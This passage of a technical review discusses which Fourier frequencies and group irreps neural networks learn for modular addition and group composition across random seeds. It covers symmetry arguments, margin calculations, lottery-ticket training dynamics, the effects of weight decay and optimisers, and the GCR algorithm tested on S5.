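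McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks modulo 66, with one or four hidden layers. In every architecture, the frequencies with exact cosets appeared disproportionately often, though some more than others. The groups of neurons for frequencies 22 and 33 were much smaller than those for other frequencies, and in networks without attention a single sine wave fitted these neurons better.

The histogram may have been flat for 91, which also has factors, because its smallest circles are larger. Modulo 66, one frequency reduces the numbers to two points and another to three, which a handful of neurons can handle exactly. Modulo 91, the smallest circles have 7 and 13 points, so an exact coset saves less work. Circle size cannot be the whole explanation, because transformers with learned attention also used frequency 6 modulo 66, which has 11 points.

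Networks also seem to learn the parity wave often with other even moduli. Modulo 118, it is frequency 59, which Chughtai and colleagues list as the sign representation. It appears in five of their eight networks for this task. If networks learned it at the same rate as the other 58 frequencies, we would expect it in about one of the eight.

### Groups in which order matters

For a general group, the valid relabellings are its automorphisms, which are the permutations α of its elements that satisfy α(ab) = α(a)α(b). Multiplication by u is an automorphism of Cₙ. The same training argument applies, with the relabelling turning the representation ρ(x) into ρ(α(x)). If some automorphism turns one irrep into another, networks must learn the two equally often over many seeds.

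Many automorphisms do not exchange any irreps. The most common kind is conjugation by a fixed element g, which sends x to gxg⁻¹. It turns an irrep ρ(x) into ρ(g)ρ(x)ρ(g)⁻¹, which is the same irrep written in a different basis, so its character is unchanged.

Every automorphism of S₅ is a conjugation, and conjugation preserves characters, so relabelling cannot exchange any of the group's irreps. This is true even of its two irreps of dimension 4. The first, the standard irrep, comes from the matrices that shuffle five coordinates, just as the 2 × 2 irrep of S₃ comes from shuffling three. Multiplying it by the sign irrep gives the second. The character of a single swap is 2 in the first and −2 in the second, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. The rates at which networks learn the irreps of S₅ can therefore differ, as they do in the measurements of Chughtai and colleagues.

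A₅, the group of the 60 rearrangements in S₅ that consist of an even number of swaps, has two interchangeable irreps of dimension 3. Both represent its elements as rotations of an icosahedron, but a rearrangement that moves all five objects round in a cycle may turn the icosahedron by 72 degrees in one irrep and by 144 degrees in the other. Conjugating A₅ by a single swap exchanges the two irreps, and this is more than a change of basis because the swap is not in A₅. Symmetry therefore predicts that networks learn these two irreps equally often, but they may learn the irreps of dimension 4 and 5 at different rates. In the eight networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on A₅, one of the three-dimensional irreps appeared seven times and the other six, while the irrep of dimension 4 appeared five times and the irrep of dimension 5 three times. These counts fit the prediction, though eight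 runs are too few to reveal a small difference.

Among the symmetric groups, only S₆ has an automorphism that exchanges irreps. It pairs the standard irrep, which has dimension 5, with another five-dimensional irrep. It also pairs the product of the standard and sign irreps with the fourth irrep of dimension 5, and exchanges the two irreps of dimension 10. All four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₆ learned the same five-dimensional irrep, and none learned its partner. If each run were equally likely to learn either, all four would agree one time in eight, so more seeds are needed to test the prediction that networks learn both equally often. The same automorphism also exchanges the subgroups of S₆ that leave one object in place with "exceptional" subgroups that do not. Stander and colleagues count the neurons for these two kinds of subgroup separately, and the counts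 should agree on average.

Dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, have some irreps that are interchangeable and others that are not. For polygons with 59 or 61 sides, automorphisms can turn any two-dimensional irrep into any other, much as they do with frequencies for a prime modulus, but they cannot turn one into the sign irrep. In the sixteen dihedral networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, a given two-dimensional irrep appeared in about a quarter of the runs on average, while the sign irrep appeared in eleven of the sixteen.

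### Numbers in ordinary text

Language models learn about numbers from text, which lacks the symmetry because some numbers are much more common than others and relabelling would change which ones. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that the embeddings of numbers in such models contain strong waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures and in older word embeddings. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same peaks. Fu, Zhou and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, with the numbers written as several digits or groups of digits. In base 10, a simple classifier could read a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 and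 10 from its embedding, and in base 15 the remainder modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers did no better than chance. When every number up to 999 was a single symbol, so that the model never had to carry between digits, the frequencies varied with the optimiser and the seed.

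## How many frequencies a network learns

One frequency is enough to add modulo a prime, but the networks described so far use anything from two frequencies to all of them. Extra frequencies increase the margin. For a set S of frequencies with equal weights, the margin is

M(S) = min over d ≠ 0 of Σ (1 − cos(2πkd/n)), summed over k in S,

where d is the distance from the right answer to a wrong one. Each term is the lead that frequency k gives the right answer over that wrong one, and the minimum picks out the wrong answer that comes closest.

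In the earlier example modulo 7, the margin was 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.5 with all three. Modulo 113, a single frequency has a margin of only 0.0015. A network can make up for a small margin with larger weights, but to match the test loss of Nanda and colleagues' main network, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 10,000. With the main network's five key frequencies, the margin is 2.41 and the required factor is about 7. Weight decay therefore heavily penalizes solutions that use a single frequency.

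The margin of m frequencies is at most mn/(n − 1), because 1 − cos(2πkd/n) averages n/(n − 1) over all wrong answers for every frequency, and the minimum cannot exceed the average. If n is odd, the full set reaches this limit because it gives every wrong answer the same score. Modulo 113, the full set has a margin of 56.5, or 1.01 per frequency, compared with 0.48 per frequency for the five in the main network.

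### Networks that learn every frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input, reaches the largest possible margin only if it uses every frequency. The theorem assumes one-hot inputs, no biases (added constants), an odd prime modulus p, data that include all p² pairs, and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 448 for p = 113.

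Larger weights always increase a positive margin, so the comparison has to fix the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues measured size with the L₂,₃ norm. This takes the ordinary length of each neuron's list of weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root of the total. For networks of norm 1, the largest possible gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one, on the worst input pair, is

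√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In every network that reaches this value, each nonzero neuron has a single frequency, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition. Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 has at least one neuron.

The cube matches the squaring activation because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and the cube of its weight vector's length by eight. A given amount of output therefore adds the same amount to the sum of cubes however the network divides it among neurons, and the best choice is the full set of frequencies, which gives the most margin per unit of output. For a ReLU neuron, doubling the weights multiplies the output by four, so the matching norm is the ordinary sum of squares that weight decay penalises.

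The theorem describes the network with the largest possible margin, which training might not find. In experiments modulo 71 with squaring neurons and an L₂,₃ penalty, however, the margin approached the theoretical maximum, nearly every neuron had exactly one frequency, and every frequency appeared. ReLU neurons trained with an ordinary L₂ penalty had only approximately one frequency each. Morwani and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for some other groups, including S₅, for which every nontrivial irrep must appear.

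Other one-hot networks with one hidden layer behave the same way. The ReLU networks of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies modulo 23, and in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, 1,024 neurons spread almost evenly over all seven frequencies modulo 15. McCracken and colleagues found about n/2 frequencies in such networks for moduli n from 59 to 66.

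Every run of these networks contains all the frequencies, so the seed can only change which neurons have which frequency. A researcher who compared only networks of this kind would conclude that strong universality holds for the frequencies, although it fails for the transformers of Nanda and colleagues on the same task.

This reasoning holds only if enough neurons stay active. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero while a few grew. If each surviving neuron in a modulo 59 task independently learned one of the 29 frequencies, a run with 200 surviving neurons would usually include all 29. A run with 50 would miss about five on average, so the set could again differ between seeds.

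### Networks that learn a handful

McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding in front of a single hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies. The embedding's effect is surprising because the embedding merges with the next matrix into one lookup table, so it does not let the network compute anything new. With 128 numbers per symbol and moduli of at most 66, it does not restrict that table either. The difference must therefore come from training. The embedding's effect is consistent with the three to five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their five main runs, since their transformers had trainable embeddings.

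To estimate how many frequencies are enough, McCracken and colleagues considered m frequencies drawn at random. Their theorem states that if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.86. Four random frequencies should therefore have at least an even chance of a margin above 0.4. The proof approximates the cosine by a parabola, so the formula is an estimate and not a strict guarantee.

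The logarithm appears because a wrong answer gets a high total score only if it is close to the right one on every circle. Each new random frequency reduces the number of such wrong answers by a roughly constant factor. Of the five sets found by Nanda and colleagues, the smallest set, {40, 44, 53}, has a margin of 0.55. The theorem shows that a few frequencies can be enough, but it doesn't imply that training will stop there.

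McCracken and colleagues then counted frequencies in trained networks, using moduli from 3 to 4,999 for networks without attention and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the average counts very well. As the modulus n rises from 113 to 4,999, ln n rises only from 4.7 to 8.5, while the number of available frequencies rises from 56 to 2,499. However, other settings changed along with the modulus. In the networks without attention, for instance, the number of neurons was eight times the modulus, and the weight decay setting fell from 0.005 to 0.0000005. The counts clearly grow slowly, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the modulus from the effects of these settings.

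In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a trainable embedding and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Modulo 59, three to five circles survived training, and which ones did depended partly on the starting weights. The average number of circles rose with the modulus when the embedding size stayed fixed, and also rose when the embedding grew from 16 to 128 numbers per symbol. Ding and colleagues compare the embedding to a limited resource that species compete for.

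Larger networks sometimes learn fewer frequencies, though. In networks trained modulo 91, McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies when they widened the hidden layer from 128 to about 8,000 neurons. Adding layers also reduced the count slightly, even though the deeper networks had lower losses and larger margins. They attribute these improvements to later layers repeating the first layer's calculation, which strengthens the right answer without adding frequencies.

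Ding and colleagues also tested how many circles a network needs by keeping one, two or three and removing the rest. With one circle the network could not do the task, with two its loss was still high, and with three the loss was close to zero.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state, give a more detailed picture. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one modulo 113 with a state of 256 numbers. It used six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54), and other runs, with between 30% and 70% of the table for training, used six to eight. Removing any one of the six from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Rangamani then removed them one after another, starting with 47. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the margin that the remaining frequencies would have if their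 weights were equal:

| Frequencies left | Margin with equal weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 15, 20, 29, 54 | 1.16 | 100% |
| 6, 15, 20, 54 | 0.97 | 100% |
| 6, 15, 20 | 0.84 | 87.3% |
| 15, 20 | 0.04 | 28.3% |
| 20 | 0.0015 | 6.2% |

With perfect cosine scores, even the last row would have 100% accuracy. But a trained network's scores contain small errors, which can change the answer if they exceed the margin. This probably explains why one circle was not enough in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The equal-weight margins are only a rough guide because the network's actual weights differ between frequencies.

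### Why an embedding or an extra layer might matter

McCracken and colleagues do not explain why an embedding or a second hidden layer has such a large effect. One possible explanation, not from their paper, is that these changes alter the weight decay penalty on each frequency.

In a one-hot ReLU network with one hidden layer, the strength α of a frequency in the logits comes from multiplying input weights by output weights. The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce α from two factors is proportional to α. An embedding or another layer adds a third factor. The squares of three equal factors of size α^(1/3) add up to 3α^(2/3), so doubling the strength raises the sum by only 59%. A few strong frequencies then need a smaller sum of squares than many weak ones with the same total strength.

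On the other hand, a small set has less margin per frequency, so it needs more total strength. If m frequencies with margin M have to produce a given gap between logits, each needs a strength proportional to 1/M. The total cost is then proportional to m/M with two factors and to m/M^(2/3) with three. Modulo 113, this gives:

| Frequencies | Margin M | Relative cost, two factors | Relative cost, three factors |
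|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 | 647 | 75 |
| 40, 44, 53 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The costs can be compared only within a column. With two factors, the full set has the lowest cost. With three, the set of five has a lower cost than the full set, which matches the switch that McCracken and colleagues observed. The calculation assumes equal strengths and perfect waves. Frequencies 40, 44 and 53 have a higher cost than the full set in both columns, yet one of Nanda and colleagues' transformers learned exactly those three, so training evidently does not always find the set with the lowest cost.

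Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, also argue that weight decay favours few frequencies when the weights are products of several matrices. In their networks, trained modulo 97, the embeddings and the output weights each formed a single circle. To explain this, they compare the circle, which uses one frequency, with a simplex, which places all 97 answers equally far apart and uses all 48 frequencies equally. This comparison leaves out the small sets of frequencies that most networks with embeddings learn. The logits in their numerical example are also so small that the right answer gets a probability of about 2% on the circle and 3% on the simplex. Giving the right answer a high probability would require much larger logits, and the circle's small margin would then matter far more. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency networks only rarely, at the edge of the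 range of training settings they searched.

The number of frequencies can also depend on how long the network trains. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 53, which generalised after about 800 passes through the training data. At that point each had several frequencies, which differed between runs. When training continued to 20,000 passes with weight decay, the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the number stayed small.

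Schiffman explains the increase by assuming that a frequency of strength α incurs a penalty of α². Halving the strength cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the total penalty is lowest when the calculation is spread over as many frequencies as possible. The derivation only requires the right answer to score higher than one of its neighbours. The conclusion still holds if the right answer must score higher than every wrong answer, because the relabelling symmetry then makes the solution with the lowest penalty use all frequencies equally. But the α² penalty treats the strength as a single weight, whereas in a transformer it is a product of several. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, which also had embeddings and strong weight decay, all but a few frequencies shrank to almost nothing. Neither penalty argument explains both this result and the increase.

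Schiffman's result also affects comparisons between seeds, because runs that have different frequencies when they first generalise would end up with the same set if training continued until each had all 26.

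## How the starting weights select the frequencies

A random embedding contains every frequency in nearly equal amounts. Training strengthens a few and removes the rest, and Ding and colleagues studied which ones remain. They define a frequency's signal as the sum of the squared magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients over all 128 columns of the embedding. With normally distributed starting weights and a modulus of 59, the 29 signals typically differ from their average by about 9%.

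To test whether the small initial differences matter, the team took ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, every time with new random weights in the hidden layers and a new split of the addition table. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived. Individual runs are harder to predict, because the same starting embedding led to different surviving frequencies in different runs.

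Experiments that changed the starting embedding support a causal link between a frequency's initial strength and its survival. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely survived. They also built embeddings with only two strong frequencies and a signal of 10⁻⁶ for each of the others. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker survived more often when its signal was closer to that of the stronger, but in some runs the network instead learned frequencies that had started near zero.

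In a related experiment, they trained a network normally, noted the two frequencies with the largest final signals, and trained again from the original embedding, keeping only those two frequencies. The second network solved the task with just these two circles and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. A network that started from two random frequencies had difficulty and ended up with at least three circles. Initial strength may not be the only reason for the difference. Some pairs of frequencies separate the right answer from the wrong ones better than others, and a pair taken from a successful network is more likely to do this well.

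The change in a frequency's signal over the first few steps also helps to predict whether the frequency survives. Weight decay shrinks all the signals at first, but the signals of frequencies that eventually survive tend to shrink more slowly. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. Unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups, this is little or no better than always predicting removal, which would be right 83% to 90% of the time because only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive.

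They also asked whether frequencies influence each other. Their first model was a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey and which contain products of two signals. It had so many coefficients that it overfitted, and the errors accumulated when they used it to compute a whole trajectory. A linear model worked better:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ,

where xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. If Aᵢⱼ is negative, a strong frequency j holds frequency i back, and if it is positive, j supports i. The fitted coefficients included both kinds. The model matched the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps well, even with a penalty that set most coefficients to zero. After that, the gradient of the loss on the embedding was close to zero, and weight decay did most of the remaining work.

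Without the penalty, the model uses 870 coefficients to fit the 29 smooth curves of a single run. A good fit therefore shows that the curves are simple, but it is weak evidence that one frequency affects another.

### Competition within a neuron

He et al. developed a theory for networks without a trainable embedding, where the frequencies compete inside each neuron. A neuron's random starting tables contain all the frequencies, and after training one frequency dominates.

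For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of its wave in the input table and β its size in the output table, with phases φ and ψ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ is zero when the phases satisfy Gromov's condition. The theory assumes that neurons square their input, that training uses the whole addition table, and that the starting weights are very small. With such small weights, the network gives every answer a probability of nearly 1/n, so the neurons do not affect each other's gradients. The frequencies within a neuron do not affect each other either. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each frequency then follows

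dα/dt = 2nαβ cos D,

dβ/dt = nα² cos D,

dD/dt = −n(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(In the paper, the last equation has a minus sign before α²/β. The plus sign follows from the paper's own equations for the two phases.)

A frequency grows if its misalignment is below 90 degrees and shrinks if it is above. Meanwhile the misalignment moves towards zero from any starting value except exactly 180 degrees. Both processes run faster when α and β are larger, so an early lead tends to increase.

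He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's random starting values affect its chance of dominating the neuron. Their Corollary 6.1 covers the case in which all frequencies in a neuron start with the same small strength, α = β = κ, and differ only in phase. The frequency with the smallest initial misalignment then comes to dominate, with probability tending to 1 as n grows. This takes time of order log n/(nκ).

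As an example, suppose frequency A starts with a misalignment of 30 degrees and frequency B with 90 degrees. Solving the equations gives the following output strengths β, in multiples of κ, with time in units of 1/(nκ):

| Time | Strength of A | Misalignment of A | Strength of B | Misalignment of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30° | 1.00 | 90° |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 9.5° | 1.11 | 38.7° |
| 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.5° | 1.54 | 10.1° |
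| 0.5 | 3.74 | 0.3° | 2.06 | 3.7° |
| 0.6 | 14.1 | 0.0° | 3.32 | 0.8° |
| 0.63 | 93 | 0.0° | 4.11 | 0.4° |

B does not grow at first because the cosine of 90 degrees is zero. By the time B's phases line up, A is much stronger. In the equations, A becomes infinitely strong at time 0.635, when B is only 4.3 times as strong as it was at the start. The equations stop describing a real network before then, because its logits are no longer close to zero.

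Starting strength also matters, since doubling both α and β makes everything happen twice as fast. On its own, B would become infinite at time 0.753, so it would match A if it started about 18% stronger. Strengths in a table of random weights vary much more than this, with a standard deviation of about half their mean. Differences in strength should therefore often outweigh differences in phase, but the corollary doesn't cover this because it assumes equal strengths. In the simulations of He and colleagues, where both varied, the frequencies that grew most had large starting strengths and small misalignments.

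The competition between frequencies can be very close. Modulo 23 there are 11 frequencies, and the two best-aligned ones start on average 15 and 30 degrees from zero. If they start equally strong, the better-aligned one has to grow roughly 500-fold before it is ten times as strong as the other. The equations hold through that much growth only if the starting weights are tiny.

The analysis also assumes squaring neurons, but He and colleagues found squaring networks unstable in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew all the others. Their ReLU networks trained reliably, but ReLU lets frequencies interact. It pushes a neuron with frequency k towards multiples rk with a strength proportional to 1/r², which accounts for the small amounts of 3k and 5k mentioned earlier.

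In the squaring equations, a frequency that is missing from the input table (α = 0) can never return. But in one run, Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the starting embedding, and the trained network still had four circles. The missing frequencies may have come back partly because their networks used an incomplete addition table, which mixes frequencies.

He and colleagues also trained one network on 75% of the table. By the time it had memorised the training examples, each neuron already had an emerging main frequency and noise at the other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise. So the selection was well under way before the network generalised.

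### What weight decay adds

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* arrives at similar equations from the statistics of the training data, without assuming in advance that Fourier waves are the right description. For each frequency in a neuron, let u, v and w be the complex Fourier coefficients of the two input tables and the output table. While the weights are small, they approximately follow

du/dt = C·w·v̄ − λu,

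dv/dt = C·w·ū − λv,

dw/dt = C·u·v − λw,

where a bar marks the complex conjugate, λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. The frequency that would first become infinite dominates the neuron, provided it is fast enough to overcome the decay.

We can make "fast enough" precise by rescaling time so that it slows down during training and never exceeds C/λ. In this rescaled time, the coefficients grow exactly as they would without weight decay, apart from a shrinking factor that is the same for all of them. A frequency that needs longer than C/λ to take off therefore never does. Because the same rescaling applies to every frequency in a neuron, weight decay cannot change which one takes off first. It only determines whether the neuron develops a frequency at all or shrinks to zero.

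The paper tested these predictions by training a network with 50 neurons on the whole addition table modulo 7, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It compared a simulation of the simplified equations with real training from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those developed the predicted one. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, because there are only three frequencies modulo 7. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the starting weights determine a neuron's frequency.

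Wide networks of this kind usually learn every frequency, so correctly predicting each neuron's frequency would still reveal little about the set the network learns. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, weight decay also determines this set. Without weight decay, every frequency remained and the network did not generalise.

### Interactions between neurons

In the equations so far, each neuron develops on its own. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe how neurons influence each other when a two-layer network starts from very small weights and minimises its squared error. Their approximation alternates between two steps:

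1. All neurons that are still close to zero, called dormant, adjust their direction independently. Each one moves towards the pattern that best matches the network's remaining error. The first to grow to a certain size becomes active.
2. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and with it the direction in which the dormant neurons move next.

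The loss therefore stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly each time the network learns a new feature. Once some neurons have learned a frequency, that frequency contributes less to the error, so the dormant neurons become more likely to learn other frequencies. The equations of He and colleagues don't include this interaction, so two neurons can settle on the same frequency without affecting each other.

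Kunin and colleagues show that networks with squaring neurons trained on modular addition learn frequencies in decreasing order of their coefficients in the vectors that represent the numbers. One-hot vectors contain all frequencies equally, so in the experiments described here only the random choices of the run can determine the order.

He and colleagues summarise two related papers by Tian. By their account, the first (2024) informally derives how frequencies develop in a network with very many neurons, and the second (2025) divides grokking into three stages. The hidden features barely change at first, then the neurons develop features independently, and finally they interact. The lottery within a neuron fits the second stage, and the shrinking error that Kunin and colleagues describe fits the third.

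### One irrep per neuron

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the lottery to every finite group. It proves that, from random starting weights, each neuron keeps a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different) and loses all the others. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, training on the complete multiplication table, and weight vectors of fixed length. It also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate only while the network's outputs are small.

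Under these conditions, training increases a quantity that the paper calls the energy of the neuron. Each irrep contributes a product of three Fourier coefficients to it, one from each of the neuron's tables. The energy is therefore higher when the neuron concentrates on one frequency. If two well-aligned frequencies share a neuron equally, each has a strength of 1/√2 in every table, because the total length is fixed at 1. Their energies add up to 2 × (1/√2)³ = 0.71, whereas a single frequency has an energy of 1. The equal mixture is a balance point, but if either frequency gains a slight advantage, that advantage grows. A random start provably ends at such a point with probability zero.

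For groups where the order of multiplication does not matter, the paper also proves that the irrep that leads at the start almost surely wins. In experiments on S₄, where the order does matter, neurons learned larger irreps more often, although for such groups the energy alone would favor small irreps, which can reach higher values. The paper attributes this result to the starting weights, because an irrep of dimension d has d² coefficients in a random table, so large irreps begin with more of the total weight.

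### The learning rule

The optimiser and the method that computes the gradients can also change the result. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares such learning rules for addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies, in networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The paper counts how many of a network's strongest input frequencies are needed to recover 95% of its full accuracy. The average was 6.7 after ordinary training with the Adam optimiser and 9.3 with deep feedback control, a method in which a controller pushes the output towards the right answer and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity.

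These two methods differ in many ways, so the study also made a more controlled comparison. It kept Adam, the training data and the starting weights, but rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer at every step so that each neuron's gradient had the same length. The table shows the test accuracy when only the strongest input frequencies remain:

| Frequencies kept | Ordinary gradients | Equalised gradients |
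|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 14% |
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

The networks with equalised gradients used more frequencies. Their method did not change. With or without equalised gradients, a sum of cosines fitted to the logits gave the right answer for every held-out pair. Individual neurons became more specialised, with 88% of their squared input weight at their strongest frequency, compared with 67% without equalised gradients.

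The main difference was in how many neurons took part. With equalised gradients, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254 of the 256. This is the number of equally strong neurons that would give the same spread of outgoing weights. If neurons specialise in one frequency, keeping more of them active probably leaves the network with more frequencies. Full accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

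Further tests traced the effect to weight decay. This version of Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the sum, so a neuron with a small gradient still takes a full-sized step, most of which shrinks its weights. Rescaling only each neuron's decay kept nearly all neurons in use, whereas rescaling the decay and gradient together left about 92 of the 256 almost unused, much as in ordinary training. The effect therefore depends on the size of a neuron's gradient relative to its decay, which is similar to the threshold in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*.

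Most of the fall in the effective number of neurons happened between memorisation and generalisation. Nearly all neurons took part when the network first fitted the training data, but the effective number had fallen to about 60% of the layer by the time test accuracy reached 95%. Switching a network to equalised gradients after it had generalised reversed the fall, with more than 95% of the layer in use again within 300 passes through the data.

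### Starting weights, data split and optimiser

When a network trains on the full table, with all examples in every step, the starting weights are the only source of randomness, and they are enough to give neurons different frequencies. Their effect on the network's whole set of frequencies is harder to isolate. Ding and colleagues found that the embedding's starting values clearly affected which frequencies survived. The remaining variation came from the hidden layers' starting weights and the data split, but the researchers redrew these together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

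*Grokking Can Be Steered* instead varied the starting weights and kept the split fixed. The modest correlation between its networks' logits, described earlier, is not clear evidence that the shared split favoured particular frequencies, because two networks that each picked seven of the 15 frequencies at random would still have about half of their picks in common.

The choice of training split probably matters more when the split covers less of the table. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* treats the missing part of the table as noise in the gradient. This noise averages zero, and its variance has an upper bound proportional to (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the share of the table used for training. When networks trained on 80% of the table with some wrong labels, their gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with gradients computed as if they had the full, correct table. At 30%, the share that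 Nanda and colleagues used, the bound is about nine times as high as at 80%. The split could then determine which frequencies a network learns when its starting weights favor several almost equally. None of these studies tested this by training networks with identical starting weights on different splits.

It is also unclear whether networks trained with different optimisers from the same starting weights would learn the same frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found that networks trained with eight other optimisers resembled the Adam networks about as much as the Adam networks resembled each other. This shows that all the optimisers lead to the same method of addition, but the networks being compared had different starting weights.

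## The claim that networks multiply representation matrices, tested across seeds

Addition modulo a prime is a poor test of strong universality because relabelling makes all its frequencies interchangeable, so two runs that each learn only a few frequencies are almost bound to differ. S₅ is a better test because no relabelling exchanges any of its irreps, so networks trained from different seeds could in principle all learn the same ones. To run this test in 2023, Chughtai and colleagues first had to work out how a network multiplies group elements when their order matters. They proposed an algorithm called group composition via representations (GCR).

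### From angles to matrices

GCR uses an irrep ρ of dimension d and has three steps.

1. The embeddings convert a and b into the d × d matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score χ(abc⁻¹), the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

As in Fourier multiplication, only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, because the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) are constants.

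Every character is largest at the identity, so the score is highest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, that is, when c = ab. If ρ is not faithful, some wrong answers tie with the right one, and the network needs another irrep to separate them.

On a cyclic group, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle ωa, and the score is 2cos(ω(a + b − c)). The Fourier multiplication that Nanda and colleagues found is therefore GCR with 2 × 2 rotation matrices.

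On S₅, a candidate's score depends only on the type of rearrangement that separates it from the right answer. For the standard irrep, the score is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, minus one. The table gives the scores for three irreps and for one combination:

| abc⁻¹ | Candidates | Standard | Sign | Standard-sign | Standard + ⅔ sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (right answer) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.67 |
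| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.33 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.67 |

The standard irrep alone has a margin of 2, because ten wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap. The sign irrep alone is not enough to identify the answer, but it lowers the scores of those ten wrong answers, so adding it to the standard irrep raises the margin to 3. The standard-sign irrep (the product of the other two) has a margin of 3 alone.

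### Inside one network

Chughtai and colleagues first examined a single network without attention, trained on S₅. If the network uses GCR, its logits should be sums of characters, which can be checked without looking at any weights. For each irrep, they calculated the correlation between the logits and the scores χ(abc⁻¹) across all 120³ (about 1.7 million) combinations of a, b and c. They call this correlation the logit similarity.

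The similarity was 0.509 for the sign irrep, 0.767 for the standard irrep and zero for the others. Because characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, the squared similarities add, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the team kept only this part, the test loss fell by 70%. Judging by the two similarities, the sign irrep was about two thirds as strong as the standard irrep, which is the proportion in the last column of the table. At that strength, single swaps are no longer the closest wrong answers.

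The weights contain the same two irreps. The standard irrep accounts for 93% of each embedding and the sign irrep for the other 7%. In a random embedding, an irrep of dimension d has an expected share of d²/120, or about 13% for the standard irrep and 0.8% for the sign. In the unembedding, 6% lies outside both irreps. No neuron mixes the two irreps. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belong to the standard irrep, seven belong to the sign, and two never switch on.

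The team then removed parts of the calculation:

| What they removed | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The sign irrep's ρ(ab), from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| The standard irrep's ρ(ab), from the neurons | 7.55 |
| The sign character, from the logits | 0.0006 |
| The standard character, from the logits | 7.23 |
| Both characters, from the logits | 7.60 |
| Both irreps, from the unembedding | 4.80 |

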